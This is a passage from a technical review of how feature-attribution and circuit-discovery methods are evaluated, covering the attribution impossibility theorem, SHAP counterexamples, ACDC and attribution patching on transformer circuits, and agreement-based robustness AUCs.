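where φⱼ(f, x) is the score of feature j for model f at input x, and X is a random draw from the baseline. If the baseline is a single input, the average is just the output for that input. A method is linear if adding two models together adds their scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Gradients and SmoothGrad are linear, but their scores don't generally add up to this difference, so the theorem does not cover them.

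Now suppose a user wants to know whether a model's output rises or falls as feature j increases near the input. Let H₁ be the set of all models in some class whose output rises, and H₀ the set of those whose output falls. The user sees only the attribution scores, written Φ(f, x), and applies a rule h that converts them into a probability of answering "rises". The rule's performance is

sensitivity = the lowest value of h(Φ(f, x)) over all f in H₁

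specificity = the lowest value of 1 − h(Φ(f, x)) over all f in H₀.

(If there is no lowest value, the definitions use the limit that the values approach from above.) The theorem states that, for a complete and linear method and a sufficiently rich class of models, every rule satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Sensitivity is TPR and 1 − specificity is FPR, so the inequality rearranges to TPR ≤ FPR, which places every rule on or below the ROC diagonal. A user who ignores the scores and answers "rises" with a fixed probability p has a TPR and an FPR of p, which is a point on the diagonal. No rule that uses the scores can do better than this guessing in the worst case.

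### Two models with the same score

The proof rests on the fact that models can behave differently near the input and still get the same attribution. Take two models that use only one feature. The input has the value 5, and the baseline is 0:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 4 | Output at 5 | Output at 6 | Score at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 10 |

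The outputs change linearly between these values. Completeness requires both scores to be 10, because both outputs rise from 0 at the baseline to 10 at the input. But increasing the feature from 5 to 6 raises model A's output and lowers model B's.

Suppose the user's rule outputs "rises" 70% of the time when the score is 10. It is right 70% of the time for model A and 30% for model B. Its sensitivity can't exceed 0.7 and its specificity can't exceed 0.3, so their sum is at most 1. The sum has the same limit for any other percentage.

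Linearity extends the idea to models with many features. Take any model and add a function g that depends only on feature j and equals zero throughout the tested neighbourhood. The model's response to small changes in feature j stays the same. SHAP and Integrated Gradients assign all the credit for g to feature j, so the feature's score changes by

−E[g(Xⱼ)].

By choosing g, we can give feature j any score we like, whatever the model does near the input.

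This construction requires the baseline to include values outside the tested neighbourhood, because otherwise g would not affect the score. The model class must also be rich enough to contain the altered models. Bilodeau and colleagues note that neural networks easily satisfy this condition. Linear models don't, because a linear model can't change its behaviour far from the input without also changing it nearby. A user could therefore recover the weights in the linear example, but no rule can recover the direction for every neural network.

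In the worst case, a user who simply thresholds the score of feature j does worse than the bound. For any threshold, the class contains a model whose output rises but whose score is below the threshold, and another whose output falls but whose score is above it. The worst-case TPR is therefore 0 and the worst-case FPR is 1, which is the bottom right corner of the ROC plot and worse than random guessing.

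Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. This is a misreading, since SHAP satisfies both completeness and linearity. The theorem limits what a user can infer from the scores of a method that satisfies both. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) does prove a conflict between requirements, but for the different problem of ranking strongly correlated features. It shows that no such ranking can be faithful, stable and complete (in another sense), because equally good models can rank the features differently.

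### From the worst case to a trained network

Researchers can infer little from the worst case about the AUC they would measure on one trained network. A single pair of models like A and B is enough to establish the bound, even if a method gives the right answer for every other model in the class. The measured AUC is computed from the features of particular inputs to one network, and it can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

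The AUC depends on whether the network behaves similarly near an input and between the baseline and that input. If the output rises steadily with a feature over its whole range, and the input lies above the baseline, a complete method tends to give the feature a positive score, which is the correct direction. If the output rises and falls many times, the score is a poor guide to the direction at any one point. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result, but any average over models depends on how likely each model is, and training doesn't pick a network at random from all possible ones.

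The experiment is therefore better evidence about ordinary networks than the theorem is. But it doesn't confirm that the theorem's mechanism explains the result, because a linear model can also put SHAP's ROC curve on the diagonal. Researchers could test between the two explanations by dividing each SHAP score by the feature's distance from its average before computing the AUC. If the AUC rose sharply, that would mean the scores contained the information but ranking the raw scores didn't reveal it. If the AUC stayed near 0.5, the explanation based on models like A and B would be more likely.

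### Whether the test asks SHAP the right question

Enouen and Liu object that SHAP was never meant to measure how sensitive a model is to small changes. They consider tests that treat SHAP scores like gradients ill-posed, because the scores describe the height of a function and not its slope. Their example is the model

f(x₁, x₂) = cos(2πx₁) + sin(2πx₂),

with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1. At x₁ = 1/4, the cosine is zero, so x₁ has a SHAP score of zero. Yet this is where the output changes fastest with x₁. The variation label could therefore be positive for a feature that SHAP ranks last, even though SHAP correctly reports that the cosine contributes nothing relative to its average.

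Bilodeau and colleagues answer that users do draw conclusions about the model's behaviour from such scores, and they cite an example from clinical trials. This is a good reason to run the test, because a clinician who reads a positive score as advice to raise a feature needs to know that the advice may be wrong. But a low AUC shows that SHAP is unsuitable for that use, not that it measured the contribution incorrectly.

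Changing the baseline might bring SHAP closer to the question. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (2021) proposes drawing it from the neighbourhood of the input. If the whole baseline lies within the range of the perturbations, the theorem no longer applies, because changes to the model outside this range can't affect the score. But in a linear model, a baseline centred on the input gives every feature a score of zero, so the AUC is 0.5 again. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) observes that such a baseline produces nonzero scores only for strongly nonlinear or even functions (an even function has the same value at equal distances on either side of a point). A baseline slightly below the input in every feature would work for a linear model, since each score would be the weight times a positive distance.

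In *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, Albini, Dervovic and colleagues (2021) design the baseline for a person who wants a different decision, using information about changes that would lead to another outcome. The scores for a rejected applicant then describe the difference from inputs the model would approve, rather than from the average applicant. On public datasets with ensembles of decision trees, their version did better than existing ones on a measure of how useful the scores are for changing decisions. They proposed that measure themselves, so the result mainly shows that a baseline chosen for a question can help answer it.

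### A relevant feature with a score of zero

Besides making small changes to the inputs, one can derive a reference from the model by asking which features are needed to guarantee a prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) uses this kind of logical reference and argues that SHAP can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones.

A model with two yes-or-no features shows how this can happen. It gives these outputs:

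| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 |

Suppose both features are 1 in the input we want to explain. When x₁ is 1, the output is 1 whatever x₂ is, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is not. Changing one feature at a time leads to the same conclusion, because switching x₁ to 0 changes the output to 2, while switching x₂ to 0 has no effect.

To compute the SHAP scores, assume that all four combinations are equally common. The average output is then 0.5. It is 1 if we know only x₁ and 1.5 if we know only x₂. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can become known gives

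score of x₁ = ½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1.5)] = 0

score of x₂ = ½ × [(1.5 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.5.

The only relevant feature gets a score of zero, and the AUC is 0. Unlike in the cosine example, two different ways of querying the model both show that x₂ doesn't matter for this input. SHAP gives x₂ credit because it makes a large difference when x₁ is 0, but x₁ is not 0 here. The calculation is correct and the scores add up to 1 − 0.5, as completeness requires, but they would mislead a user who wants to know what determined this prediction.

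### Explanations at one point and at many

Enouen and Liu also argue that SHAP can answer the questions in the theorem if the user computes it at many points. They change one feature at a time and calculate the SHAP scores for every altered input, which they call the SHAP trace. In the example with models A and B, the score at 6 would be 12 for model A and 8 for model B, which reveals the direction. This is consistent with Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, which concerns the scores at a single input.

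However, the trace succeeds for a trivial reason. SHAP is complete, so the scores at each altered input add up to the model's output minus a constant. Adding up the scores at each of 20 altered inputs therefore recovers the same 20 outputs as running the model on those inputs directly.

Enouen and Liu see interactions between features as the real limitation of SHAP. They prove that SHAP can distinguish all the models in a class only if the models have no interactions. As a practical check, they suggest training an additive model, which adds up separate functions of single features, on the same data. If it is as accurate as the original model, developers can generally trust SHAP on that dataset. The check can't guarantee a good AUC for direction, because a linear model passes it and SHAP may still score 0.5.

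Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, are more pessimistic about explanations of single predictions. They start with all the models in a class that give the same output for an input, then keep only those that also get the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining models are, as a group, less able to fit random labels than the starting set. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, and even for additive models built from such trees, where Enouen and Liu's theorem is most favourable to SHAP. The two results are compatible because Enouen and Liu use the whole trace.

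The proof for deep trees resembles the construction with g. Apart from the average output, the SHAP scores at an input depend only on the model's outputs at points that share at least one feature value with it. A deep tree can fit any finite sample of other points using regions small enough to exclude every point that shares a value with the input. The scores therefore barely constrain the tree's outputs elsewhere. If the tree's depth is limited, it has less freedom to fit other points this way, and SHAP becomes informative.

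Gradients have the opposite weakness. To change a SHAP score without changing the model's response near the input, one alters the model far away. To change a gradient, one alters the model in a tiny region around the input. Günther and colleagues show that gradients are uninformative even for functions that are almost linear but may have small ripples. Consider

f(x) = x + 0.01 × sin(1000x)

for x between 0 and 1. Over a tenth of this range the output clearly rises, but the gradient is negative at about 47% of points. SmoothGrad's averaging would reduce the problem. Gradients are informative if the function's slope is limited and can't change too quickly.

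These results concern whole classes of possible models, so, like the theorem, they don't show how much a SHAP score reveals about a typical trained tree or network. The standard is also easy to meet once a class is restricted, because even a small reduction in the ability to fit random labels counts. Günther and colleagues recommend that developers give users more than the explanation alone, such as a guarantee that it changes only slowly around the input.

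### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users first define the question and then run the model repeatedly to answer it, which can work better than many attribution methods that are more complex. This approach has an advantage in their benchmark because the reference also comes from repeated runs. A method that used the same 20 copies would reproduce the labels exactly and get an AUC of 1.

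For a table with ten features, this takes 200 runs per input, so there is little reason to use an attribution method instead. A 224 × 224-pixel photograph would need about a million runs if each pixel counted as one feature, while a gradient scores all the pixels with roughly the computation of a few runs. An attribution method may then be worth using as a faster approximation, and a researcher can compute the exact labels for a few photographs to measure how good the approximation is. Here the attribution AUC measures what the user wants to know, provided the user cares about small changes to single pixels.

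## Connections inside transformer models

Researchers can also run a model repeatedly while changing its internal signals instead of its inputs. Each attribution score then applies to a connection between parts of the model, and the reference is a list of the connections that carry out a task.

Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. A transformer consists mainly of attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and MLPs, which process each position separately. Each component can use the outputs of earlier ones, so we can draw the model as a graph, with a connection from each component to every later one that can use its output. A circuit is the subset of connections that researchers say carries out a particular task.

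The most studied task is indirect object identification (IOI). The model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

### Scoring a connection

Activation patching measures how much one connection matters:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and record a number L, such as how much higher the model scores "Mary" than "John".
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, in which a third name replaces the second "John" so that there is no correct answer. Save the signal on every connection.
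3. Run the original prompt again, but replace the signal on one connection with its saved value. The connection's score is the absolute change in L.

The third step takes one run per connection, and the graph of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, has 32,923 connections. Attribution patching estimates all the scores from two runs and one gradient calculation:

score ≈ |(corrupted signal − original signal) × gradient of L|.

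Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies Input × Gradient to internal signals, with the corrupted prompt as the baseline. A variant, EAP-IG, instead uses Integrated Gradients along a path between the original and corrupted prompts.

### Circuits found by hand

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) treated circuit discovery as classifying each connection as in the circuit or out of it. They used circuits from earlier research as the reference for five tasks. The tasks were IOI, completing a year so that a war ends after it began (Greater-Than), predicting the next variable name in a program's documentation (Docstring), and two small list-processing programs that a tool called Tracr had compiled into transformer weights.

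The team compared three methods. ACDC, their own, works backwards from the output and deletes a connection if patching it changes the model's predictions by less than a threshold. Subnetwork Probing (SP) learns which components to keep by balancing performance against size. HISP ranks components by a gradient score and keeps the highest. These were the AUCs for connections, using signals from corrupted prompts:

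| Task | Connections in the reference | ACDC | SP | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 1,041 | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Greater-Than | 262 | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Docstring | 37 | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Tracr: proportions | 10 | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 |
| Tracr: reversing a list | 15 | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 |

ACDC's results depended heavily on the settings. Replacing deleted signals with zeros raised its AUC to 1.0 on both Tracr programs but lowered it to 0.539 on IOI. When deletions on IOI were evaluated by the difference between the two names' scores instead of by the model's whole set of predictions, ACDC's AUC was 0.589, well below HISP's 0.836.

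These AUCs also don't have the usual pairwise meaning. ACDC produces a separate circuit for each threshold instead of one ranking, and the team joined the resulting points with steps that give the smallest possible area. For a single circuit with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1, these steps would give an area of 0.72, while straight lines would give 0.85. An AUC of 0.2 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the method ranked the connections backwards.

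Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, ran the same test on the three language tasks. Attribution patching had the highest AUC on two of them and ACDC on the third. HISP already used almost the same formula but scored whole components, so attribution patching's scoring of individual connections probably explains much of the difference between their results.

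Attribution patching performed best by AUC even though it estimated activation patching poorly. On Docstring, its scores explained only 27% of the variance in the activation patching scores. A poor estimate can still have a high AUC because AUC depends only on how the connections are ranked, and because the reference labels came from earlier researchers' findings, not from the exact effect of each connection.

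The main weakness, which Conmy and colleagues acknowledge, is that people found the reference circuits by hand, so the circuits probably include unnecessary connections and miss important ones. The IOI reference is especially likely to include unnecessary connections because of how the team built it. Earlier researchers had described groups of attention heads and the links between groups. The team turned each link into connections between every head in one group and every head in the other, and added all connections between these heads and the MLPs.

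Docstring has examples of both errors. The original researchers had listed two heads that were irrelevant to the task, which Conmy and colleagues left out of their reference. ACDC also found a head missing from the original list, and the original researchers later added it to improve their circuit. A benchmark based on the original list would have counted it as a false alarm. Even the corrected reference did not reproduce the model's behaviour. With only its 37 connections intact, the model on average scored the correct variable name 1.6 points below a wrong one, whereas the full model scored it 0.48 points above.

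### Training a transformer to contain a circuit

The Tracr programs avoid this problem because their circuits are known, as in the hand-built graph networks. But most of their weights are zero, unlike those of a trained model. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained 86 small transformers to contain known circuits, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit.

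Suppose a program counts the x's in a list and then divides by the list's length. During training, the researchers run the transformer on list A but replace the signal from the component chosen for counting with the signal it produces on list B. The correct output is then B's count divided by A's length. Training penalizes any other answer, which forces the chosen component to do the counting.

Gupta and colleagues found that this training alone did not stop components outside the intended circuit from affecting the output. They therefore also swapped the signals of those components and penalized any change in the answer. They trained the main models until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on held-out data.

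The guarantee is still incomplete. Components outside the circuit may contribute a constant amount that swapping signals between two inputs doesn't reveal. Setting these components' signals to zero did affect the output, and the researchers acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely correct. In the IOI model, each step of the circuit corresponds to a whole layer with four attention heads. If only one head performs the step, a reference that marks all four is too broad, as were the watermark regions when a network needed only part of them.

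On 16 of these models, ACDC had significantly higher AUCs than SP and attribution patching, but did not differ significantly from EAP-IG. A randomly chosen ACDC result beat a randomly chosen SP result about 74% of the time. On the hand-found circuits, by contrast, attribution patching had outperformed ACDC on two of three tasks.

The new ranking may partly reflect how the researchers trained the models. They found very small gradients, possibly because they had trained the models to perfection, and this would disadvantage methods based on a single gradient. The models are also tiny and perform one task each. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on them will not give faithful results on large language models, but the small gradients could cause a method to fail on these models even if it would work on other models.

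### Models without a known circuit

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that study the inside of language models, use AUC only where they know the circuit. For this they trained one six-layer transformer on IOI, closely following InterpBench. For GPT-2 Small and three larger models, they measure how well circuits of different sizes preserve the model's behaviour:

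f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty)),

where m is the difference between the scores of the correct answer and the answer to the corrupted prompt. In the empty circuit, all signals come from the corrupted prompt. If m is 4 for the full model, 3 for the circuit and 0 for the empty circuit, f is 0.75.

The researchers compute f for circuits that keep between 0.1% and 100% of the connections, and summarize the resulting curve in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, much like the area under an insertion curve. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. The two can disagree because a circuit may outperform the full model by leaving out components that work against the correct answer. If f were 1.5 at every size, CPR would be 1.5, which is excellent, but CMD would be 0.5, which is poor. CPR is more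 suitable when searching for components that help with the task, and CMD when explaining everything the model does.

Here are results for IOI, with AUC from the model with the known circuit and the other two measures from GPT-2 Small:

| Method | AUC | CMD (lower is better) | CPR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact activation patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 2.30 |
| Attribution patching, corrupted prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 | 1.20 |
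| Attribution patching, average signals | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| EAP-IG, path between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 1.85 |
| EAP-IG, path between internal signals | 0.81 | 0.03 | 1.82 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Exact activation patching has the worst AUC, below that of random scores, but the best CMD and CPR. Across the ten methods with results for both models, the rank correlation between AUC and CMD is about zero. Excluding exact activation patching raises it only to about 0.35. A researcher who chose a method for GPT-2 Small by its AUC on the known circuit could therefore choose one with a poor CMD.

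Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor AUC of exact patching. They ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and it tests connections one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing several together. AUC on a single small model may also be unreliable, since random scores got an AUC of 0.44 when they should average 0.5.

CMD and CPR have their own bias towards methods that, like them, replace deleted signals with those from a corrupted prompt. They also can't show whether a circuit is complete, because a circuit can have an f of 1 even if it leaves out a backup route in the model. Mueller and colleagues included the known circuit partly because AUC does penalize such omissions.

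Later work has relied on the measures that need no reference. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on MIB in which three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. It ranks the methods by CPR and CMD and gives no AUC for any of them. Combining several scoring methods raised the best CPR on GPT-2 Small from 2.30 to 2.43.

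### More than one valid circuit

A perfect list of connections may not exist, even in principle. Suppose a model gives the right answer if either of two connections carries the right signal. ACDC deletes whichever connection it tests first, because the other still works, and then has to keep the second. Testing them in the opposite order produces a circuit that shares no connections with the first but works equally well. If the reference marks both connections, either circuit scores lower for omitting one, as with the two fluorine atoms. If it marks only the connection that ACDC deleted, the AUC is just below 0.5.

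*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines circuit non-uniqueness as the existence of two different circuits that both preserve the model's performance on a task within a chosen tolerance. In the strong form, the two circuits share few connections.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for this in five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a word from earlier in a sequence. The researchers ran ACDC three times on each model under each of five conditions, which included common words and rare words. This gave 75 circuits.

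In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits from the same condition. Yet across the five models, circuits tested on data from another run averaged between 99.0% and 101.7% of their accuracy on their own data.

Using any one of these circuits as the reference would give the others a lower AUC, although they perform the task just as well. Pairs of circuits from the same condition in the largest model have an average Jaccard index of 0.385, and a circuit contains about 2.8% of the model's 80,581 connections. If one such circuit were the reference for another of the same size, the second would have a TPR of about 0.56 and an FPR of about 0.013, which gives an AUC of 0.77.

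Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect different mechanisms by training small transformers that either copied an answer from the prompt or recalled a memorized one, depending on the first word. The overlap between circuits was 0.789 for the same rule and 0.211 for different rules. Connections found only in one rule's circuits did not help on the other rule, but in the copying experiment, connections found in only one condition helped almost as much in the others.

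The toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) gives an extreme example on GPT-2 Small. One method's circuit scored a perfect 1.000 for preserving IOI performance, but none of its highest-ranked attention heads were in the hand-found circuit. Another method recovered two-thirds of the heads in the hand-found circuit but scored only 0.217 for preserving performance. The first method's circuit might still contain some heads from the hand-found circuit lower in its ranking, but anyone comparing only the top-ranked heads would have rejected it.

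Whether a task has one correct circuit depends on how "circuit" is defined. If a circuit is any small set of connections that preserves performance, a task may have many, just as a molecule can satisfy a rule in more than one way. Scoring a method against the valid circuit it matches best would be fairer, but nobody can list every valid circuit in a model with tens of thousands of connections. If a circuit is every connection that can affect the model's answer, there is only one. But in a trained model that circuit may include nearly every connection, so the researcher must decide how small an effect still counts.

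This choice largely doesn't arise with InterpBench, because its training penalizes components outside the circuit if they affect the answer. This makes the reference more trustworthy, but it also removes the backup routes that make circuits hard to identify in ordinary language models.

Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend extracting a circuit several times and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. In all but the smallest model, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy. These connections would make a more stable reference than a single circuit, but a reference built from ACDC runs could favour ACDC over methods that find a different valid circuit.

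## Agreement between several models in place of a reference

Attribution AUC requires a label for every feature, and for most real data nobody can supply one. In *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) still use the ROC curve, but they classify data points instead of features. Each data point is one row of a table, such as one loan applicant. Its score is the robustness of its explanation, which is high if the explanation hardly changes when the input changes slightly. The point's label is whether three models predict the same class for it.

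The AUC is then the chance that a random data point on which the models agree has a more robust explanation than a random one on which they disagree. A follow-up by the same team, *Beyond single-model XAI* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025), calls this AUC a "goodness measure" for a model and its explanation under an "agreement assumption". This agreement is between the models' predictions, not between a model and a reference about which features matter.

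### Robustness as the score, concordance as the label

To score a data point x, the researchers make 100 slightly altered copies of it and discard those for which the prediction changes. They explain the prediction for x and for each remaining copy x′, then average the rank correlations:

R(x) = (1/|N|) × Σ ρ(e(x), e(x′)),

where N is the set of remaining copies, e(x) is the list of attribution scores for x, and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. Suppose an explanation ranks income first, debt second and age third. A copy with the same ranking has a correlation of 1, and a copy that swaps debt and age has a correlation of 0.5. If these are the only two copies, the robustness is 0.75.

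R can be negative, because a copy that reverses the ranking has a correlation of −1, although Vascotto and colleagues state that R always lies between 0 and 1. A threshold that stops at 0 would never select a data point with negative robustness, so the ROC curve would end before the top right corner.

A data point counts as robust if R(x) reaches the threshold. The two rates are

TPR = (robust points on which the models agree) / (all points on which they agree)

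FPR = (robust points on which the models disagree) / (all points on which they disagree).

We call the second group contested. In the 2024 study, the test data for heloc, a home-equity credit dataset, had 375 uncontested and 125 contested points. At a threshold of 0.80, 296 of the uncontested points and 64 of the contested ones were robust, so the TPR was 0.79 and the FPR was 0.51.

The researchers chose this test because nobody knows how robust an explanation should be, and experts often can't check thousands of explanations. They argue that robustness is a property of a region of the data. If a point has a robust explanation, other models should also give robust explanations in that region. In a non-robust region, both the explanations and the predictions of several models should differ.

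The part about predictions is plausible near a decision boundary, where a small difference between two models can change the class. But explanations don't have to be unstable there, because the gradient of a linear model, for example, is the same for every input, including those on the boundary.

### Three networks and four ways to compute robustness

The 2024 study trained three neural networks of different sizes on each of eight datasets. For each network, it combined the scores from three attribution methods in two ways. The methods were Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT, which traces the difference between the network's output and its output on a baseline input back to the features. The mean scales each method's scores to the same overall size and averages them. The ensemble takes a weighted average of the methods' feature rankings and moves a feature down if the methods disagree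 about its sign. The ensemble avoids a problem with the mean, which gives a feature 0 if the three methods score it v, v and −2v.

They also made the altered copies in two ways. The first adds random noise to the numbers and occasionally changes a category. The second divides the data into clusters of about ten points and finds the most central member of each, called its medoid. It then moves the data point a small part of the way, about 5% by default, towards the medoid of a nearby cluster. This keeps the copies similar to the network's training data.

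These are the AUCs, averaged over the three networks:

| Dataset | Contested points | Ensemble, medoid copies | Mean, medoid copies | Ensemble, noisy copies | Mean, noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beans | 23 of 500 | 0.571 | 0.485 | 0.484 | 0.407 |
| Cancer | 4 of 50 | 0.735 | 0.740 | 0.677 | 0.661 |
| Mushroom | 0 of 400 | undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| White wine | 14 of 200 | 0.476 | 0.593 | 0.482 | 0.661 |
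| Adult | 101 of 1,000 | 0.702 | 0.670 | 0.828 | 0.808 |
| Bank | 56 of 1,000 | 0.667 | 0.388 | 0.661 | 0.470 |
| Heloc | 125 of 500 | 0.664 | 0.667 | 0.626 | 0.588 |
| Ocean | about 1,550 of 10,000 | 0.519 | 0.513 | 0.435 | 0.405 |

Vascotto and colleagues conclude that the ensemble is better than the mean on average, and that medoid copies give larger AUCs than noisy ones on most datasets. The averages support them, but the differences are small. Over the seven datasets with an AUC, the ensemble averages 0.62 with medoid copies and 0.60 with noisy ones, compared with 0.58 and 0.57 for the mean. The highest AUC in the table, 0.828 on adult (census data), comes from noisy copies, which the researchers consider less realistic.

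The paper prints an AUC of 0.0000 for all four mushroom entries, although it states in the text that the AUC cannot be computed for this dataset. All three networks classified the mushrooms perfectly, so there were no contested points to compare with the uncontested ones. A real AUC of 0 would mean that every contested mushroom had a more robust explanation than every uncontested one. Including the printed zero lowers the average for the ensemble with medoid copies from 0.62 to 0.54.

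A high AUC also doesn't mean that explanations are robust. On the bank data, the largest of the three networks had the highest ROC curve, and the researchers suggest that a deeper network is better able to produce robust explanations there. But the curve shows only that robustness separated contested from uncontested points better for this network.

### Three kinds of model

The 2025 study used five of the datasets, with two classes in each, and replaced the three networks with three different kinds of model: a neural network, a k-nearest-neighbours model (k-NN) and a random forest. The k-NN model gives a data point the most common class among the training examples most similar to it, and the random forest takes a vote among 25 decision trees.

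Each model got its own attribution method. For the network the researchers used DeepLIFT, and for the other two they invented new methods:

- For k-NN, they find the nearest training examples of the predicted class and of the other class. A feature scores high if the data point is much closer to the first group than to the second on that feature.
- For the random forest, they follow the data point through each tree and give credit to the features used at the splits. Trees that voted for the other class count against their features.

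They scaled each explanation to the same overall size and averaged the three. If one model predicted a different class from the other two, they first multiplied its scores by −1 so that all three explanations referred to the same class. These are the AUCs:

| Dataset | Uncontested / contested points | k-NN | Random forest | Neural network | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 802 / 198 | 0.4480 | 0.5417 | 0.6970 | 0.5901 |
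| Bank | 929 / 71 | 0.4128 | 0.6257 | 0.3861 | 0.6097 |
| Heloc | 358 / 142 | 0.6573 | 0.6049 | 0.6748 | 0.6095 |
| Cancer | 46 / 4 | 0.8397 | 0.9212 | 0.7120 | 0.9212 |
| White wine | 176 / 24 | 0.5088 | 0.4698 | 0.0469 | 0.4951 |

Vascotto and colleagues read the table as a sign that the averaged explanation can be good and that k-NN's explanations are the least effective. The averaged explanation is never the sole winner on any dataset, but it has the highest mean AUC (0.65), followed by the random forest (0.63).

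The averaged explanation's score also depends on the label, because it uses the same three models whose agreement the label records, and the change of sign applies only to contested points. If the models relied on different features, averaging could cancel more of the scores at those points and make the ranking less stable. Some of the averaged explanation's AUC may therefore come from the averaging rule.

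### Four contested points and a doubtful zero

The highest AUC in the 2025 study, 0.9212, comes from 46 uncontested and 4 contested points in the cancer data, which make 184 pairs. Random scores would do as well only about once in a thousand tries, so robustness probably separated the two groups. Comparing methods on this dataset is much riskier. The difference between 0.9212 and k-NN's 0.8397 is 15 pairs, and each contested point appears in 46 pairs, so moving one of them in the ranking could reverse the order of the methods.

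The robustness estimate for one of the four points is hardly more than a guess, because it averages only two correlations. For the averaged explanation, the researchers kept an altered copy of a point only if none of the three models changed its prediction. An average of 90 out of 100 copies remained for the cancer points on which the models agreed, but two remained for the one point on which only the neural network disagreed.

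Discarding copies also hides some of the instability the test is supposed to detect. Near a decision boundary, the discarded copies are the ones that cross it, and their explanations probably differ most. Vascotto and colleagues suggest using the number of remaining copies as another sign of robustness. On the cancer, white wine and bank datasets, contested points had far fewer remaining copies than uncontested ones. On heloc, contested points had more when the random forest or the neural network was the model that disagreed with the others.

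On white wine, the neural network had the most robust explanations (an average of 92.96%, compared with 69.55% for k-NN and 66.60% for the random forest) but an AUC of only 0.0469. A high average is compatible with a low AUC, because the AUC depends only on the order of the points. But an AUC this low would mean that the contested wine had the more robust explanation in about 95% of the 4,224 pairs. Reversing the score, so that a robust explanation counts as a warning, would then detect contested wines with an AUC of about 0.95.

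This may be a misprint. The other three AUCs for white wine are between 0.47 and 0.51, and 0.469 would fit among them. The wine result can't be checked against a curve because the study plots ROC curves only for bank and heloc. But a reversal is possible. On the bank data, the neural network's AUC was 0.3861 with 71 contested points, too low to be explained by chance, and here too the network had the most robust explanations of the three models. Even without the wine result, the researchers' assumption fails for the neural network on the bank data.

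### Stable explanations of the wrong features

An attribution method can score well on this measure without identifying the features a model uses. Suppose a model approves loans by income alone, although its inputs also include debt, age and postcode. The attribution method gives every applicant far from the cutoff the same ranking, with postcode first and income last, and gives applicants near the cutoff random scores. Robustness is 1 far from the cutoff and about 0 near it. If the three models disagree about exactly the applicants near the cutoff, the AUC is 1.

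A second method gives income a score of 1 and every other feature a score of 0 for all applicants, which describes the model correctly every time. But its explanations never change, so every pair ties and its AUC is 0.5. Against a reference that marks income as the only relevant feature, this method would have an attribution AUC of 1, while the first method would get 0 on every applicant far from the cutoff.

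Any other explanation that is identical for every input would also be perfectly robust. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) notes that the most stable explanation possible is a constant one, which may be nonsense. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) adds that trying to make an explanation less sensitive to the input can reduce its faithfulness. The AUC is a better measure than average robustness in this respect, because a constant explanation gets 100% for robustness but only 0.5 for AUC. However, six of the 20 AUCs in the 2025 study were below 0.5.

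The researchers also used average robustness to choose which methods to test, and left out SHAP and LIME as too unstable. In the 2025 study, SHAP's average robustness for the neural networks was between 9% and 36%, compared with 79% to 98% for DeepLIFT. But the AUC doesn't depend on the average. If SHAP's robustness were 30% on every uncontested point and 10% on every contested one, its AUC would be 1. The low averages are a good reason to be careful with SHAP on these data, but they don't show how it would have ranked by AUC or whether DeepLIFT described the networks better.

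### The same answer for different reasons

Even when three models agree on a prediction, they may have used different features. If a table lists both a person's age and year of birth, one model can use only age and another only year of birth. The two models will agree on practically everyone, but faithful explanations of them will have no relevant feature in common.

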